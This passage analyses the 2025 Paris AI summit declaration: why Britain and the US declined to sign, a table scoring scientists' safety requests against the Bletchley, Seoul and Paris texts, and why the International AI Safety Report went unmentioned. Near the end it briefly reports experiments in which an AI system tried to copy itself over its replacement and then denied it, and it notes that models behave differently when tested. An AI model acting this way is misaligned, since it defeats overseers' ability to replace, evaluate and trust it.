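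Other sources give the number as 61. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", but Climate Action counts 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 63. The higher country count is probably later. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée said on the day that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. It is therefore reasonable to speak of 58 states on the corrected list and 61 in later counts.

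On any count, the Paris declaration has about twice as many signatories as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 28 states and the EU. Much of the increase comes from EU members. They make up 21 of the 36 states on the corrected Paris list that had not been at Bletchley, and the EU had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration as a bloc. The other 15 include Mexico, South Africa, Senegal, Morocco, Thailand, Kazakhstan and New Zealand. New Zealand had already joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

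Of the 28 Bletchley states, 22 are on the first Paris list. The six missing are Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. China is on both lists, although it did not join the intergovernmental statement at Seoul.

The Paris declaration gained many signatures but lost those of the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, and the United States. The American absence matters more to the scientists' agenda than the total number of signatures, because a declaration on frontier AI can do little without the country where companies build most of it.

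### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Britain at first gave almost no reason for not signing. Pineau and colleagues reported that the prime minister's spokesperson said talks were continuing and the government would sign only what was in the national interest. Later that day the government said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security".

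The British government has repeated these two complaints ever since. Lord Vallance, a technology minister, restated them almost word for word in a written answer on 26 February (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He had been asked whether Britain would suggest amendments, and he named none. In April, Baroness Kramer asked him in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the complaints in a letter to a member of the Lords but did not identify any sentence in the declaration that had caused them.

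Britain's objection, at face value, is that the declaration was too weak. The text partly supports this, since it doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks and excludes military uses. But a person close to the government thought the wording "too restrictive", according to a Financial Times report preserved in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. A government source also told Reuters of concerns about particular language that Britain could not amend, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025).

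These accounts may all be true, since a text can be vague on security and too restrictive on something else. It is impossible to tell without the disputed words. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Britain is unlikely to have objected to sustainability as such, since it signed a separate statement on it at the same summit, and another on cybersecurity.

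Many people suspected that Britain was just following the United States. Politico's *UK, US snub Paris AI summit statement* (2025) reported that Britain looked unlikely to sign after American officials had expressed reservations about the wording. Talks ran late into Monday night and resumed on Tuesday morning. Downing Street denied the connection. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US". Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that the prime minister's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This answer was less convincing, because the two governments had just been negotiating over the same page and a half of text.

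The American government seems never to have officially stated its reasons for not signing. It gave none on the day, and Law Gazette reported that it declined to give them. Many reporters attributed the decision to Vice-President JD Vance's objections to "excessive regulation", which he attacked in his speech at the summit, but the declaration does not regulate anything.

The remaining accounts of the American objections are second-hand. Politico reported that Trump administration officials disliked the phrase "inclusive and sustainable". The Times reported that the United States had pushed to remove such language; a copy of the article is online as Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. No report from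 the summit describes the Americans objecting to anything about safety or catastrophic risk, or asking for more of it.

Their refusal was easy to foresee. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI safety institute, told Transformer before the summit that signing a text like the leaked draft would not be in the new administration's interests. He thought Britain should then "strongly consider also declining".

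Later events fit the complaint about multilateralism better than the one about vocabulary. In February 2026 the United States joined 87 other countries and organisations in endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, the next summit's declaration. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as built on principles of "inclusive, human-centric AI development". Britain endorsed it too, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the head of the American delegation spoke at the summit of "the rejection of global governance". The administration could evidently accept the word "inclusive" by then, but this is weak evidence of what its officials had objected to a year earlier, in their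 fourth week in office.

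## How many of the scientists' requests appear in the Paris text?

The Paris declaration makes a firm promise on one of the twelve requests, sharing the benefits of AI broadly. It weakly addresses two more, an international body and continued support for safety institutes and summits, and omits the other nine. The texts that governments agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul went further, though neither came close to what the scientists wanted.

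### The scoring rule

A summit text can treat a request in four ways, worth from 0 to 3 points:

- Absent (0): the text has nothing on the request. General words such as "safe" or "responsible" do not count.
- Mentioned (1): the text touches on the request, or on a much weaker version of it.
- Endorsed as a goal (2): the governments support the request, or a substantial part of it, without saying who will act or when.
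- Promised (3): the governments say that they will do it, or plan to, and name an actor or a date. "We" is not a named actor, since otherwise almost every sentence in these documents would be a promise.

Acknowledging that AI could cause a catastrophe requires no further action, so a plain statement earns 2 points and the highest possible total is 35. A request with several parts gets a single score. For example, a date for the next summit does not earn 3 points if the text offers no money for safety institutes.

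The marks measure what governments wrote. They do not measure what governments did afterwards, or whether the scientists had persuaded them.

The table takes the Bletchley wording from the UK government, the Seoul wording from the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the Paris wording from the Prime Minister of Canada. It uses the Ministerial Statement for Seoul because that is the most detailed of the Seoul texts and so presents that summit most favourably.

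| Request | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge catastrophic risk | Endorsed: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Endorsed: "severe risks" from chemical or biological weapons and from AI that can "evade human oversight" | Absent |
| 2. Red lines | Absent | Mentioned: "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval" | Absent |
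| 3. Registration | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 4. Independent audits | Mentioned: "tools for safety testing" and "relevant public sector capability" | Endorsed: "promoting credible external evaluations" | Absent |
| 5. Safety cases | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Early-warning thresholds | Absent | Promised: proposals "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France" | Absent |
| 7. Emergency preparation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
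| 8. International body | Mentioned: a "network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" | Mentioned: "partnerships between AI safety institutes" | Mentioned: a UN "Global Dialogue on AI governance" and scientific panel |
| 9. Safety institutes and summits | Endorsed: "future international AI Safety Summits" | Endorsed: "the unique role of AI safety institutes" | Mentioned: the first two summits were "essential" |
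| 10. A third of research budgets for safety | Mentioned: "continue research on frontier AI safety" | Mentioned: "the need to advance the science of AI safety" | Absent |
| 11. Verification research | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 12. Share the benefits | Endorsed: "for good and for all" | Endorsed: "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably" | Promised: "Founding members have launched" a platform, and a footnote names them |
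| **Points (out of 35)** | **9** | **14** | **5** |

Several marks were borderline. The ministers at Seoul described dangers that overlap with three of the five Beijing red lines: help with weapons, replication without human approval, and deception. They left out power seeking and cyberattacks and did not forbid anything, so the passage counts only as a mention of red lines. At Bletchley the governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as concerns but did not describe anything an AI system should never be able to do.

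The international body is the hardest request to score, because each summit offered a different substitute. The Ditchley statement (IDAIS, 2023) also asked for a "global network" of safety research and governance institutions, and the research network in the Bletchley Declaration is fairly close to that. But the Bletchley network would not bring regulators together to agree on minimum rules, which was the point of the Venice proposal. The Seoul ministers came closest, because they planned to write common testing guidelines through their safety institutes. None of these substitutes is the body the scientists had in mind, so all three get the same mark.

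### The near matches in the Paris text

The top mark for sharing benefits is a little generous. The public interest AI platform has nine named founders, and neither of the earlier texts has an equivalent. But in the Beijing statement, as published by IDAIS, the scientists had paired this request with another, calling for measures to stop "the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies while ensuring broad access to the benefits". The Paris signatories included access but left out the controls. Sharing benefits is also the request that governments were most likely to support without prompting from scientists, which is a reason to calculate the totals without it as well.

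The passage on the platform is also the only place where the Paris declaration uses the word "audit". It lists audit among the things the platform will support, between transparency and computing power. This could usefully help public bodies or small organisations check AI systems, but it does not require frontier developers to undergo an audit.

The UN initiatives deserve more credit than critics of the summit usually give them. The UN set up the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel in 2025 and 2026, according to a document published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A standing scientific panel with UN backing could give governments the shared understanding of risk that the scientists thought was missing. But an advisory panel cannot make states adopt safety measures, which the Venice body was meant to do. The ITU document similarly describes one type of safety check, verifiable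 limits on what an AI system may do, as still lacking an "institutional home".

The Paris declaration also got some credit for praising the earlier summits, although its signatories did not write that the series should continue. The series did continue, with a summit in New Delhi a year later.

The declaration does not mention safety institutes, but France, India and China all set up such bodies around the time of the summit, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He welcomes this but adds that the new bodies mostly join up existing organisations without new resources. The scientists had asked for well-funded institutes, so this request would get only partial credit even if it were scored on actions.

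The passage on "voluntary commitments" is the most disputed. At Seoul, companies had promised to assess the risks of their models throughout development and use, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They had also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris signatories only noted these pledges, although they could have kept up the pressure by welcoming them, renewing them, or asking for a progress report.

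Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes a stronger early draft in which the signatories "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the pledges. He also reports that the work of the safety institutes' network was dropped from the declaration. The leaked draft dated 30 January already had the final wording, so the negotiators had probably removed the monitoring promise by then. If they had kept it, the declaration might have earned a point on audits or thresholds, since someone would have had to check what the companies had done.

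At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also only "note" the company pledges in their declaration, issued on the same day as the pledges, so the verb is not in itself a retreat. By Paris, however, the companies' deadline had arrived. Twelve companies eventually published safety frameworks, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), so the governments had something to assess and chose not to.

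### The unkept plan on thresholds

The most specific promise in any of the three texts is in paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The ministers made this promise more than three months before the scientists asked for early-warning thresholds in Venice.

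The ministers had stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" on thresholds, but others soon described the plan in stronger terms. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". That summer the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* described 27 countries and 16 companies as having "committed to setting risk thresholds", which overstated what the countries had promised. A fair test of the plan is therefore whether the governments produced any proposals, not whether they agreed on a threshold.

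A usable proposal must specify a dangerous capability, the level at which it becomes too dangerous, a test that shows when a model has reached that level, and what happens next. The ministers had started on only the first of these. They named two kinds of capability: meaningfully helping "non-state actors" to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also listed factors to consider, such as a model's safeguards and where people would use it.

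Most of the visible work went through the OECD. The consultation went out in the name of the three co-chairs of its expert group on AI futures, including Stuart Russell, who had also convened the scientists' dialogues. The organisers extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October 2024. The consultation asked basic questions, including which kinds of threshold would be useful and what should happen to a system that exceeded one. The organisers noted that the EU and the United States already had thresholds based on the computing used in training, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. But these were each jurisdiction's own rules for reporting and oversight, not a shared definition of severe risk.

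The OECD also surveyed experts that autumn. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to judge 98 statements, and 166 took part. Most respondents agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, that neither companies nor governments should set it alone, and that companies should disclose any breach. They also agreed that the amount of computing used in training should not alone determine whether a system is unacceptably risky.

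The experts largely disagreed on the details a proposal would have needed, including how to set the thresholds, how to justify them and how many there should be. They agreed that a company should report a breach, but not on what else it should do. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. More may have shared this doubt than said so, because the survey had no direct question about it, and Schuett and colleagues admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

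In November 2024 the organisers presented early results to the expert group. According to the meeting summary published by the OECD (2025), participants compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense because danger rises sharply above a certain speed. They were less sure that every AI risk behaves like this. Some also distinguished how risky a model is, which can be measured at least in principle, from how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement. Better science would help measure the risk but would not settle how much of it to accept.

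The one official product that month was a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose members included France, issued it at its first meeting, in San Francisco on 21 November. The statement has six principles, including transparency and reproducibility, according to BABL AI's *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco*. It would help governments carry out the third step, testing, but it did not set a level of risk. The network also had only ten members, compared with the 28 parties to the Seoul plan.

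In February 2025 the discussion of thresholds was still at an early stage. On the 7th, four days before the Paris declaration, the OECD and Britain's AI safety institute held a two-hour session on the subject just outside Paris. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), refers to the Seoul "ambition" but describes an ongoing conversation about whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to express a shared view of risk. The first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The organisers would hardly have presented the event this way if the governments had already agreed on proposals.

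The session did at least show why setting risk thresholds was hard. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that American aviation rules accept a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work with a number like this because they know what an aircraft is for and have decades of records on failures. Frontier models have countless uses and change every few months, and there are few past disasters to count. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it. The organisers concluded that the talks in Paris had "started this urgent process", although the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals by then.

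The Seoul governments do not seem to have published a joint proposal, either before Paris or since. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private. But in August 2025 Schuett and colleagues, three of whom worked for the OECD division that had organised the consultation, still considered it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, does not appear to have a public threshold either. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) that such matters belonged to the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, and that his own department "does not set thresholds" in these fields.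 He did not say whether any of the four had set one.

The Paris signatories did not mention any of this. Transformer had already noticed that the leaked draft contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them later. The difficulty of the subject excuses the governments for not having a number by February 2025, but not for failing to set a new date, which would have taken one sentence.

### Does the result depend on the scoring?

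A different scorer would change some of the marks, so it is worth checking how much the comparison depends on them.

| Way of counting | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule (out of 35) | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Without the request to share benefits (out of 32) | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Looser rule (out of 35) | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Requests endorsed or promised (out of 12) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
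| Requests promised (out of 12) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the request to share benefits is left out, the Paris declaration's score drops sharply to 2 points, one for the UN initiatives and one for praising the earlier summits. Governments did not endorse any of the remaining requests in the declaration, even as a goal.

The looser rule gives a point for any words on the same broad subject. A call for transparency counts towards registration, for example, and a reminder that developers are responsible for safety counts towards safety cases. Paris gains 5 points for its references to safety, transparency, audit and the company pledges, which touch on both thresholds and safety cases. But Bletchley also gains 5 and Seoul gains 4, because their texts have even more of this general language, so the gaps stay almost the same.

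Paris ties with Seoul, at one each, only when promises alone are counted. The Seoul ministers promised proposals on dangerous AI and did not deliver them, while nine governments in Paris endorsed a platform for public interest AI. This count, the strictest, treats the two promises as equal although only Seoul's is about preventing a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution in relying on it.

A more serious objection is that the documents differ in kind. According to the Council of the European Union, one of the two days in Paris was for heads of state and government, and leaders usually sign shorter and more general texts than ministers do. The Seoul Declaration may be the better comparison, because leaders adopted it, the day before the ministers issued their statement.

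By the main rule, the Seoul Declaration earns only 6 points, one more than Paris. The leaders supported creating and expanding safety institutes and looked forward to the next summit, which together earn 2 points. They also wanted to bridge digital divides, which earns 2 points for shared benefits. They mentioned networks between institutes and cooperation on safety research, worth 1 point each, but not catastrophic or severe risks, red lines or thresholds. The annex to their declaration adds 2 points because it refers to stronger public testing and to monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

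The decline from Seoul to Paris is therefore much smaller than it appears, because comparing the detailed Seoul text with the Paris declaration partly means comparing what ministers agreed with what leaders agreed. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says Paris ignored the Seoul promises on thresholds "entirely". The Paris text does omit them, but the leaders at Seoul had not mentioned thresholds either.

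The objection only partly excuses the Paris text. At Seoul the leaders could be vague because their ministers supplied the detail a day later. Bletchley also produced a second document alongside the main declaration, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records a session where leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies to discuss testing. The closest equivalent in Paris is the statement by Singh and Verdier on the governance working group, but it gives the views of two officials rather than the signatories and contains none of the scientists' specific measures.

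The comparison with Bletchley is fairer, because that declaration was also the main text of its summit and China signed both. The score fell from 9 points at Bletchley to 5 in Paris, or from 7 to 2 without the sharing of benefits. Paris had about twice as many signatories, which makes specific language harder to agree on, but it was also the only one of the three summits held after the scientists had published all twelve requests.

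### How much the earlier summits had offered

Four of the nine requests missing from the Paris declaration had never been in a main summit text. Neither the Bletchley governments nor the Seoul ministers had taken up registration, safety cases, emergency preparation or verification research. These were among the scientists' most demanding requests, and registration had been on their list from the start.

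The Paris text did lose the other five: the acknowledgement of catastrophic risk, red lines, audits, thresholds, and research on safety. But the earlier commitments on these had mostly been modest. The scientists wanted governments to require independent audits, but the Seoul ministers wrote only of their "increasing role in promoting" external evaluations, and only for models that could pose severe risks. They recognised a "role to establish frameworks" for managing risk but did not say that they would make any rule compulsory. Both texts expressed support for research on safety, but neither committed a share of any budget to it.

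The Bletchley Declaration is even more cautious. It repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", often to leave a decision to each country or company. Governments would act on frontier risks "as appropriate", and they encouraged developers to be transparent in a "context-appropriate" way. They also urged one another to keep regulation "pro-innovation and proportionate", wording that would also have suited the Paris declaration.

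These texts did not require any frontier developer to change anything. A company could have trained and released a model that crossed every one of the Beijing red lines without breaking any rule that governments had agreed at a summit. If success means compulsory rules, the scientists had not achieved any before Paris that the declaration could have weakened.

The Paris declaration omits a description of the problem that governments had already agreed on. At Bletchley, governments including those of the United States and China had agreed in writing that AI could do catastrophic harm. Repeating that statement in Paris would not have required a budget, a regulator or an agreed test, so the practical difficulties that held up the thresholds cannot explain its absence.

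## Why did the declaration not mention the International AI Safety Report?

Mentioning the International AI Safety Report would have been even easier for governments than repeating the Bletchley warning, because they had asked for the report themselves. The French organisers do not seem to have given a public reason for leaving it out. The evidence suggests that they thought the scientific stage was over, preferred a future UN panel to a project with a British secretariat, and doubted the extreme risks that Bengio and his colleagues had studied. The evidence does not support the simplest explanation, that the report came out too late.

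### What governments had asked for

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to support an independent international study of what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses, according to the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain, the host, asked Bengio to lead the work and gave him a secretariat inside its AI safety institute. An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit.

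Ninety-six experts contributed to the full January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the members of an advisory panel, though the British government says neither governments nor companies had any influence over the content. France chose Guillaume Avrin, who worked for the French state's AI coordination office, according to the panel list in the UK government's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025). China chose Zeng Yi, an IDAIS signatory.

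The report's overlap with the scientists' dialogues extended beyond Zeng. Bengio and colleagues list his three fellow IDAIS conveners, Russell, Yao and Zhang, as authors of the interim edition.

All this makes the omission harder to excuse than the absence of a proposal such as registration. A government doesn't owe a reply to scientists who met on their own initiative. It is odder for a government to commission a study, nominate an adviser to it, and then not mention it in the declaration from the meeting it was written for.

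### What the experts found

The experts wanted to establish what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them. The best systems now matched people with doctorates on tests in biology, chemistry and physics, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Bengio's research institute in Quebec. They could also find security flaws in software, and they were getting better at acting as agents, which plan and pursue a goal without supervision.

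The experts sorted the risks into three groups:

- Malicious use: cyberattacks, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and help with making biological weapons.
- Malfunctions: biased or unreliable systems, and possibly loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which come from widespread use: disruption to jobs, loss of privacy, and damage to the environment.

Loss of control is therefore one risk in one of the report's groups. The systemic risks overlap with the Paris agenda, since the declaration's observatories were to study AI's effects on jobs and energy. The experts also discussed open models at length and acknowledged the importance of open source, another French cause, according to a summit summary in the library of AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency. France could have cited the safety report in support of its own priorities without mentioning catastrophe.

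The experts wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Bengio explained in Paris that scientists have different expectations of when AI might reach human-level intelligence, and so interpret the risks differently. Wildeford summarises the report as finding that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and that methods for managing the risks are at an early stage but can improve. A government that welcomed the report would therefore not have committed itself to any particular view of how likely a disaster is.

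### The sentence that disappeared after Seoul

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers noted the interim edition of the safety report, resolved to support further reports of the kind, and wrote that they "look forward to the final publication" ahead of the summit in France. Unlike their proposals on thresholds, the final report arrived in time, twelve days before the summit opened.

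France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, were among the 27 states that adopted the Seoul text, in which they said they looked forward to the safety report. Twenty-one of the 27, and the EU, later signed the Paris declaration, which did not mention the report.

The drafters could easily have included the International AI Safety Report in the declaration's list of earlier AI initiatives, or beside the praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They named "science" as one of the three principles behind their actions, but the only scientific body they mentioned was the UN panel, which did not exist yet.

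It is unclear whether anyone proposed mentioning the safety report. Hersey, who compared an early draft of the declaration with the final version, does not report any mention of it in either.

### How Bengio presented it in Paris

Bengio presented the safety report several times that week, mostly at other organisations' events. On 6 February he spoke at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a leading French university, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He said evidence of new dangers such as biological attacks and cyberattacks was "steadily appearing". He also thought that the low-cost Chinese model DeepSeek, released the month before, had sped up the race between developers.

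The official scientific event that day was a separate conference on AI and society, held by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, helped to open it. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley computer scientist and statistician, gave the keynote, according to the IP Paris programme. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presents this conference as the scientific start of the week and does not list Bengio's talk. ENS's *AI in the city* mentions that Bouverot also chaired the board of the ENS, where Bengio spoke, which suggests the venue was not hostile to him. This is weak evidence either way, though, because a board chair may have no hand in a university's events.

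At a Tony Blair Institute event on 9 February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told Bengio that the safety report was "very, very long" and that she had managed only the first 100 of the Chinese version's 400 pages, according to Hersey. Hersey took this as disparagement, though it may have been partly a joke. If a former diplomat with a professional interest in AI stopped after a quarter of the report, few ministers are likely to have finished it.

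On the last day of the summit, Bengio was scheduled to speak for ten minutes, from 5.45 pm, at a conference on testing AI that the think tank Renaissance Numérique had organised with Microsoft and two other partners. He described experiments in which an AI system learned from its documents that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself over the new version, and then denied having done so, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025). He found this "interesting, but not really funny".

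The British government states on its page that the safety report "was presented at the AI Action Summit", but gives no details. People who cared about the report gave less flattering accounts. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the organisers relegated discussion of it to "a back room". Transformer uses the same phrase, adding "quite literally", and Wildeford complains that it was left to one of many side events. None of them identifies the room, and they may not all mean the same session.

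These writers all wanted a summit about frontier risk, so they were likely to notice a slight. Still, the ten minutes at the end of the last day fit their description, and none of the accounts describes Bengio presenting the findings to the heads of government. Alistair Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist, attended a workshop of national safety institutes that week. He writes in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that speakers there thought the summit should have heard more about the safety report. Expectations had been higher before the summit, when the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, listed the completed report among the likely results.

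### Possible reasons for the omission

The organisers' press kit comes closest to an official explanation. Its chapter on trust in AI describes three public goods, "science, solutions and standards". According to the kit, Bletchley had started the work on a scientific consensus, and now "the time has come" for technical tools and common standards. The passage clearly alludes to Bengio's project but does not name it. The summary in AI for Good's library gives a similar account, calling the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules".

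On this view, an earlier summit had started the safety report, and the Paris summit had moved on from it. The kit is good evidence of what the organisers wanted from their programme, though it does not discuss the wording of the declaration. This is a strange way to treat the science, because the experts had just asked for urgent research on how fast AI will advance, how models work inside, and how to make them behave reliably. No one can write good standards for reliable behaviour until researchers know how to achieve it.

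There is also plenty of evidence that the organisers doubted the extreme risks. Before the summit, Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". She promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" in her introduction to the press kit. Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

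This doubt probably helps explain the back room. It explains less well why the declaration didn't mention the safety report, because most of the report is about more familiar problems, including ones that the French government cared about. The government was also divided. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, praised the experts' work when it came out and wanted it to continue "in the long term", as quoted in Electronic Specifier's *First International AI safety report*. She expected it to inform "crucial discussions" in Paris. Ministers often give such praise, but her government could have included it in the declaration.

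Of the possible explanations, a preference for the UN has the most support in the declaration's text. The signatories promised to start a UN scientific panel that would do a similar job to Bengio's group. According to the press kit, France also wanted to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement behind the panel. CSIS reports that some European officials preferred existing channels, including the UN panel, to further summits.

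*Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reported in December 2024 that a new global forum was expected, with contributions from the OECD and the safety institutes. By 4 February, the drafts of the declaration gave the UN more prominence than the OECD, according to *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025).

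The signatories also wanted to avoid "duplication" in AI governance, and two international scientific assessments could easily look like duplication. Britain had said that it would provide the report's secretariat only until the countries involved agreed on a long-term home. According to a UK government press release, it expected talks under the Global Digital Compact, among others, to inform that choice. Some governments may have thought that praising the British-run project would prejudge the decision. This is inference, because no negotiator has described such a discussion. The signatories could also have supported both assessments, by welcoming the finished report and asking the UN panel to build on it.

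Timing probably does not explain the omission. The leaked draft is dated 30 January, the day after the safety report came out, so the drafters certainly had no time to absorb its 298 pages. The British government's page also seems to have had no French summary until 18 February, a week after the summit. But the drafters needed only the title to mention the report. They had known since Seoul that the final edition was coming, and the interim one had been public for eight months. They also had time to add a mention later, because they were still changing a sentence on governance in February. The declaration even mentions a summit in Kigali that had not taken place yet, so being new did not rule the report out.

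The safety report contained nothing for governments to adopt because, as Bengio stressed in Paris, "it doesn't make any recommendations, it doesn't give out any priority". This would explain why the signatories did not promise to implement it, but they could still have acknowledged it, as the Seoul ministers did with the interim edition.

The safety report's findings were easy to confuse with the opinions of its chairman, Bengio. At the ENS, he called for heavier international regulation and said his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years. A picture caption in Free Malaysia Today then attributed the call for tighter regulation to the report. A diplomat who made the same mistake might have seen a mention of the report as support for Bengio's politics, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

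The remaining possibility is American pressure. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the same three objections. If this is right, the Americans objected to some language about safety, and the other press accounts of their position leave that objection out.

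Their demands cannot have had much effect on the text, however, since the final declaration still covers the environment and the UN. The safety report was also already missing on 30 January, ten days into President Trump's term. The drafters might have left it out in advance to please the new administration, but then it would have been odd to keep "inclusive and sustainable" in the title.

### What the silence cost

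Work on the report continued despite the omission. Britain kept the secretariat and Bengio stayed on as chair. The experts also began to publish shorter updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. The first update, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and what they meant for the risks. It includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

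The second full edition, which involved more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote it to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence had grown by then. AI systems matched or beat experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, and models increasingly behaved differently when they were being tested, which makes the tests less informative.

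According to the summary by Bengio and colleagues, the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations nominated advisers this time, compared with 30 nations the year before. China and Britain were still among the backers, but the United States was not. Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content or been withdrawing from international projects in general, as it did from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The US Department of Commerce, which was named on the 2025 edition, did not comment.

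The declaration's omission of the report probably doesn't explain why the United States no longer backed the report a year later. The US administration had refused to sign the declaration, so a favorable mention of the report in it would have been unlikely to secure American support.

The safety report also got a better reception at the next summit. In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Bengio discussed it on a panel with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital affairs, and the director of Britain's institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The French position seems to have softened too. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, made working towards an international consensus on AI safety one of its digital priorities, according to *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter from the French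 AI safety centre CeSIA.

The omission mattered mainly because it meant governments never had to respond to the report's findings. Bengio's project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summary of each assessment line by line. That process is slow and lets governments soften the language, but they cannot easily disown the result afterwards. The AI experts, by contrast, kept full control of their text, so no government had to accept any of it. A summit declaration was the obvious place for governments to accept the findings together, even if they only acknowledged that the risks deserved attention.

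China's signature would have been the most valuable. China had nominated an adviser for the report but had not joined the ministers in Seoul in welcoming its interim edition. In Paris it was ready to sign a joint text. If that text had included a single sentence about the report, China and 36 states that had not been at Bletchley could have put their names to a shared account of the evidence, although the United States would still not have signed.

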